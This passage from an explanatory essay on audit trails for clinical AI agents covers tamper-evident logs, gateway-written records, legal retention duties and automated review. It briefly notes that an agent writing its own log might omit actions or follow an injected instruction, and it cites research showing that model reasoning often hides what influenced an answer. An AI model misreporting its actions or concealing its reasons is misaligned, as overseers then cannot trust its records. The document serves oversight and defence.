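Someone with full control of the file can do that. Cutting off the end is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without the escalation. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test with four entries, in which the software detected a change to the first entry and refused to add a new entry. It also states that such a chain can't reveal a missing end without an external anchor.

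An anchor is a copy of the latest fingerprint, stored where the clinic's administrators can't change it. If the clinic sent the fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside service every ten minutes, nobody could rewrite entries unnoticed except those made since the last copy. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) also proposes cryptographically signing each tool call, so that someone without the signing key can't forge a replacement.

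A chain or signature can't reveal an event that nobody logged or correct an entry that was false from the start. If the gateway recorded the wrong physician at 3:11, the chain would preserve that error.

### Why the gateway should write the log

The agent shouldn't write its own log, because the log can contain the same kinds of errors as the rest of the model's output. The model might leave out a failed search as unimportant, or leave out an export because of an injected instruction. Health Samurai argues that the server has to audit every call because prompt instructions don't enforce anything. In the citalopram case, the gateway already handles each call and holds the EHR token, so it can write the log and keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

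The gateway should write one log entry before a call runs and another when it finishes. If it only wrote the second entry, a crash during the call could leave a prescription with no record of who requested it. If the gateway can't write to the log, it should block the call, since a prescription renewal can wait for a person to handle it. Software that nurses need in an emergency should instead keep working and store its entries locally until the log is available again.

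The gateway's log still misses any action that bypasses the gateway, so other systems need their own logs. HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event record it, and expects duplicates. If the EHR's log lists three reads by the renewal agent and the gateway's log lists only two, either a read bypassed the gateway or there was a logging fault.

Tallam instead proposes a single record that links each decision to the controls that carried it out. This would be much easier to read, but one faulty component could affect the whole record. A clinic can keep separate logs and still assemble a combined view later by giving every entry for a tool call the same transaction number.

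### The model's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some researchers want this text in the audit trail. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, call for audit trails that document an agent's reasoning path. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that this reasoning has to be recorded as it happens, because software can't in general reconstruct it from saved system states.

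The reasoning text is worth saving for that reason, but it may not be an accurate account of why the model acted. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking, when a hint changed a model's answer, whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but an investigator can't assume the problem has gone.

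The text is more useful as evidence of what information the model had. Suppose the renewal agent's reasoning mentions methadone although no logged search returned it. The model might have guessed, but the investigator has a good reason to look for a leak, perhaps from a cache. Reasoning that never mentions methadone doesn't prove that the model had no access to that information. Some vendors return only a summary of the reasoning, which is weaker evidence.

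Running the agent again may not settle the question either. Models usually generate text partly at random, and small rounding differences on the vendor's servers can change the output even when this randomness is switched off. The vendor may also have updated or retired the model by Monday, and the patient's chart will have changed.

If the clinic saved what each tool returned and the same model is still available, it can repeat the run many times with the original data, then again with one fact changed. Suppose the agent escalates in 3 of 100 runs with the original medication list and in 96 of 100 with methadone added. That would be much better evidence that the missing drug mattered than any explanation the model wrote, although it wouldn't prove what happened in the original run.

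### Legal duties

HIPAA's security rule requires systems that contain or use electronic PHI to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity", according to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*. The rule doesn't list the fields that a log must contain. Hospitals must also have procedures for regularly reviewing records such as audit logs and access reports, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A hospital that kept a perfect log of an agent's activity but never reviewed it would therefore have a compliance problem.

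HIPAA doesn't clearly require hospitals to keep audit logs for six years, though many people say it does. eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* applies the six-year period to written policies and to records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires a hospital to document. This clearly covers a logging policy, but the text doesn't mention raw log entries. Keeping logs for six years is still sensible for agents that affect prescriptions, because a complaint may arrive long after the event.

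More specific US rules may come with the postponed update to the security rule, which has changed little since 2003, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026).

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organization using the system. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a medical agent could meet Article 12 without recording every field in the citalopram entries.

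Like the Act's human oversight duties, these duties have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Whether they cover a renewal agent depends mainly on whether the agent counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

Article 9 of the European Health Data Space regulation gives patients the right to find out who opened their data through the shared service for health professionals, which data they opened, and when. This information must be free and remain available for at least three years. EHR systems will also need a standard logging component. Like the right to restrict access, these duties start in March 2029 or March 2031, depending on the type of record.

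That gives patients more than HIPAA, whose right to an account of disclosures leaves out those made for treatment, payment and healthcare operations. But Article 9 refers to healthcare providers and "other individuals", so a patient might see the covering physician's name without learning that an agent did the reading. The regulation doesn't prevent a hospital from naming both, which would be more honest.

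### Keeping sensitive data out of the log

An audit trail can reveal the information that the clinic's access rules protect. If the entry for a refused search named the addiction clinic, it would disclose the patient's treatment to anyone who could read the log. HL7 warns that audit records contain very sensitive information and says access to them should be tightly controlled.

*ClinGuard* reduces the risk by storing pointers to clinical records and a hash of the information that the system received. An investigator with permission can follow the pointers, while an administrator who only maintains the log doesn't see the potassium result. The pointers work only if the EHR keeps old versions of its records. A plain hash of a short value gives little protection, because anyone can hash all plausible potassium results and find the match. The clinic should add a secret value before hashing.

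Storing a pointer and a hash in the log instead of the full text also lets the clinic delete a letter later and still verify the rest of the log. If the full text were in a chained entry, removing it would break the chain. Once the letter is deleted, an investigator can no longer read what the agent read, so the clinic has to decide in advance how long to keep the text in high-risk cases.

### Reviewing more entries than people can read

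A log is of little use until somebody reviews it, as OpenAI's delay in finding the Medicare intrusion showed. Agents make review harder because they produce so many entries. If a clinic's agent handles 60 renewals a day, makes 25 tool calls for each, and three systems log every call, that produces 4,500 entries a day. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 12.5 hours.

Hospitals have tried automated review of staff access to records for years. *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records* (Boxwala, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reports on two models trained on 1,291 accesses that privacy officers had labeled suspicious or appropriate. The better model detected 79% of 58 accesses that separate investigations had found inappropriate, the other detected 76%, and a simpler baseline method detected none.

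Those results don't show how many false alarms a reviewer would get. Suppose a similar tool checks 1,500 tool calls a day, one of which is improper, and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. It would produce about 15 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in 20 would be real. Reviewers would probably start dismissing the flags, much as physicians stop looking for errors in drafts that are usually right.

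Another approach is to set aside the accesses that have an obvious explanation. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre looked for reasons elsewhere in the hospital's database, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the chart. They could explain more than 94% of accesses in a log from the University of Michigan's health system. But an explanation doesn't show that an access was proper, because a doctor who has an appointment with a patient might also read ten years of psychiatric notes that she doesn't need for the visit.

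Both studies dealt with human staff, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for AI agents. Some signs of human snooping, such as a shared surname or home address, are useless for an agent. But an agent's log can include the task, which a human access log rarely does. If the task is a citalopram renewal, software can compare each record the agent reads with the list approved for that task and flag an HIV test, without any machine learning. I would start with exact checks like this and add human review of a random sample, since the approved list may be wrong.

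### Monitoring staff through the agent's log

The log of an agent's work also records what the people working with it do. It would show that the covering physician took 12 minutes to accept the fainting case, how long she had each draft open, and how often she overruled the agent. *A global log for medical AI* notes that EHR audit logs can already measure clinical work.

Some of this monitoring protects patients, because it can reveal that someone is signing drafts without reading them. But a manager could use the same figures to rank physicians by speed, which would encourage them to sign without reading. Physicians might also avoid recording doubts about a draft if they expected a lawyer to find them later.

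The clinic should therefore tell staff what the log contains and who may search it. It could give managers only totals for the whole clinic and require a stated reason, such as a patient complaint, before anyone looks up one physician's approvals. The audit trail should also record those searches.
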